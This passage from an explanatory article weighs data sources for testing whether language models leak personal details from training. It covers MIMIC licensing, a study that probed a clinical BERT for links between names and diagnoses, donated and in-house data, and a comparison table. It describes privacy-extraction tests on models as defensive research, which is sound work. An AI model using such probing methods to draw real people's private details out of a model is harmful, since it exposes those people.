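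MIMIC is a series of databases of patient records from a hospital in Boston. Its makers removed names and other identifying details before sharing it. The hospital's ethics board waived the need for patients' consent. To get access, researchers must take a course in research on human subjects, have their application approved and sign a data use agreement, according to MIT, which helped create the databases. The databases are distributed by the website PhysioNet (2026), whose licence allows only scientific research and forbids users to share their access or try to identify anyone. Users who come across a detail that might identify a patient must report where it is.

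These terms prohibit an obvious privacy test: training a model on MIMIC and then trying to identify the patients, even to show that the model is unsafe. The data also has few names left in it. MIT explains that three underscores replace each identifying detail in the newer notes.

The rules on commercial models have become stricter. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) said that the agreement prohibits sending the data to companies such as OpenAI, but suggested a Microsoft service on which users could opt out of human review. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) repeats the prohibition, no longer suggests a particular service, and strongly recommends running models locally. Anyone who uses an outside service must make sure that the provider doesn't keep the data, train on it or let staff read it.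 The notice warns that even services advertising "zero data retention" may not meet these requirements. A tester who can't verify all this must not use the service, which in practice excludes most closed models.

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) tells researchers to treat a model trained on MIMIC as sensitive too, and to share it only through PhysioNet, under the same agreement as the records.

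### Invented names in real hospital notes

One way to test for leaks without real identities is to put invented names into real notes. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) did this in *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* using MIMIC-III, an older version in which placeholders marked each first name and surname. They gave every patient a new name drawn from US population data and used it throughout that patient's notes. The newer notes use the same underscores for every kind of removed detail, so a tester would first have to work out which had been names. If the researchers had used a hospital's original records, they could not have released the data for others to repeat the work.

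They trained BERT, a model that fills in missing words, on the notes. For each of the 27,906 patients named in at least one note, they then tested whether the model could link the name to the patient's illnesses. They measured this by AUC, the chance that the model ranked an illness the patient had above one the patient didn't have. The model scored 0.614, and random guessing would score 0.5. But a list of illnesses ordered by how common they were in the hospital, which ignored the name, scored 0.926, so it would have been far more useful than the model for guessing a patient's diagnosis.

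Names were rare in the notes, so Lehman and colleagues tried adding the patient's name to every sentence. This barely changed the score, which was 0.616. They then tried training a model only on sentences of the form "Mr Farnborough is a patient with asthma". With a different list of illnesses, that model scored 0.784, below the 0.933 for ranking illnesses by frequency. They also could not tell which names the model had trained on, and their best attempt with the ordinary notes scored 0.510.

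These results are reassuring about BERT but are weak evidence about current models. BERT was not designed to write text, and Lehman and colleagues warned that larger models and models that do write text might leak more. Despite their results, they advised researchers to release only models trained on notes without identifying details. The method is now more useful than the results because it keeps the real language of a hospital, including its abbreviations and repeated phrases, and the tester knows exactly which names went in.

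It does have two of the weaknesses of synthetic records. Every patient got a unique surname, so relatives in the notes never share one. Each surname also belonged to at least 400 people in the population data, so some full names probably belong to real people, whose names now appear beside a stranger's diagnosis. The agreement that protects the patients also helps protect these people by keeping the notes from the public.

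### Donated data and tests inside an organization

People can also donate their own records. A volunteer who hands over a mailbox after reading what the test involves has given better consent than anyone in the Enron, Avocado or MIMIC data. But she can consent only for herself, and her mailbox also contains other people's messages, which may include private details such as a new home number. The tester can ask her main correspondents for permission and delete everyone else's messages, but this breaks up the conversations. Volunteers may also remove their most private messages before donating, which would make the results look safer than they should. If a volunteer later changes her mind, the tester can delete her files but can't remove her details from a model that others have already downloaded, so models trained on donated data are best kept private.

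The organization that holds the records can instead run the test itself, as Szep and colleagues did. Their ethics board approved the study and decided that they did not need patients' consent. The records never left the hospital's systems, and the researchers released their code but not the models trained on patient data. They argued that neither synthetic nor anonymized data could have answered their question. Their results offer some support for this, since the synthetic documents and the hospital records gave conflicting results.

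The work needed only one graphics processor, with at most 24 hours for each round of fine-tuning and 12 for each attack. Marking the personal details was harder. The researchers marked the pathology reports by hand with help from medical staff. For the discharge summaries, they combined search patterns, a language model and manual checks.

When an organization tests a model on private data it holds, outsiders can't check the result, and the organization may prefer a favorable one. It can reduce both problems by inviting an independent tester to run her own scripts on its machines and take away only the totals. They should agree on the targets, prompts and number of attempts beforehand, and she should have the right to publish whatever she finds.

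AI laboratories are in the best position to run such tests because they know what their models trained on. Google and OpenAI have published tests that used planted secrets, and Meta has published one that used the Enron emails to test another developer's model. But none of these tests measured how many real people's details a commercial model gave out. A laboratory could publish that count without revealing any of the details. It would also need to report the number of targets, how it chose them, the prompts it used and how many attempts it made at each target.

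### Choosing the data

The table compares the four kinds of data. A tester can combine them, for instance by planting canaries in licensed records or by developing a script on synthetic emails before running it once on real ones.

| | Leaked records | Planted canaries | Synthetic records | Licensed or in-house records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | High for the people and period they come from | Usually low, higher for model-written letters | Moderate, with regular patterns and few links between people | High, though invented names may have to replace missing ones |
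| Known training history | Only if the developer publishes its data | Exact for that training run | Exact for new records, less certain once they are public | Good for the tester's own training, less certain for the base model |
| Consent of the people described | None | Not needed | Not needed, if no real details slip in | Often replaced by permission from an owner or ethics board |
| Reproducibility | Good, if papers name the version and release their target lists | Good, for anyone who can repeat the training | Good, if the records and code are public | Limited to approved users, or to the organization itself |
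| Cost | Free to download, but needs secure handling | Almost nothing for the strings, plus a training run | $280 for PANORAMA, plus a training run | Fees or courses, approval, secure machines and often a training run |
| Question it answers best | Does this existing model reveal real details from its training data? | How strongly does this way of training memorize a rare string? | How do repetition, type of document or unlearning change what a model retains about a person? | Would a model trained on records like these leak them? |
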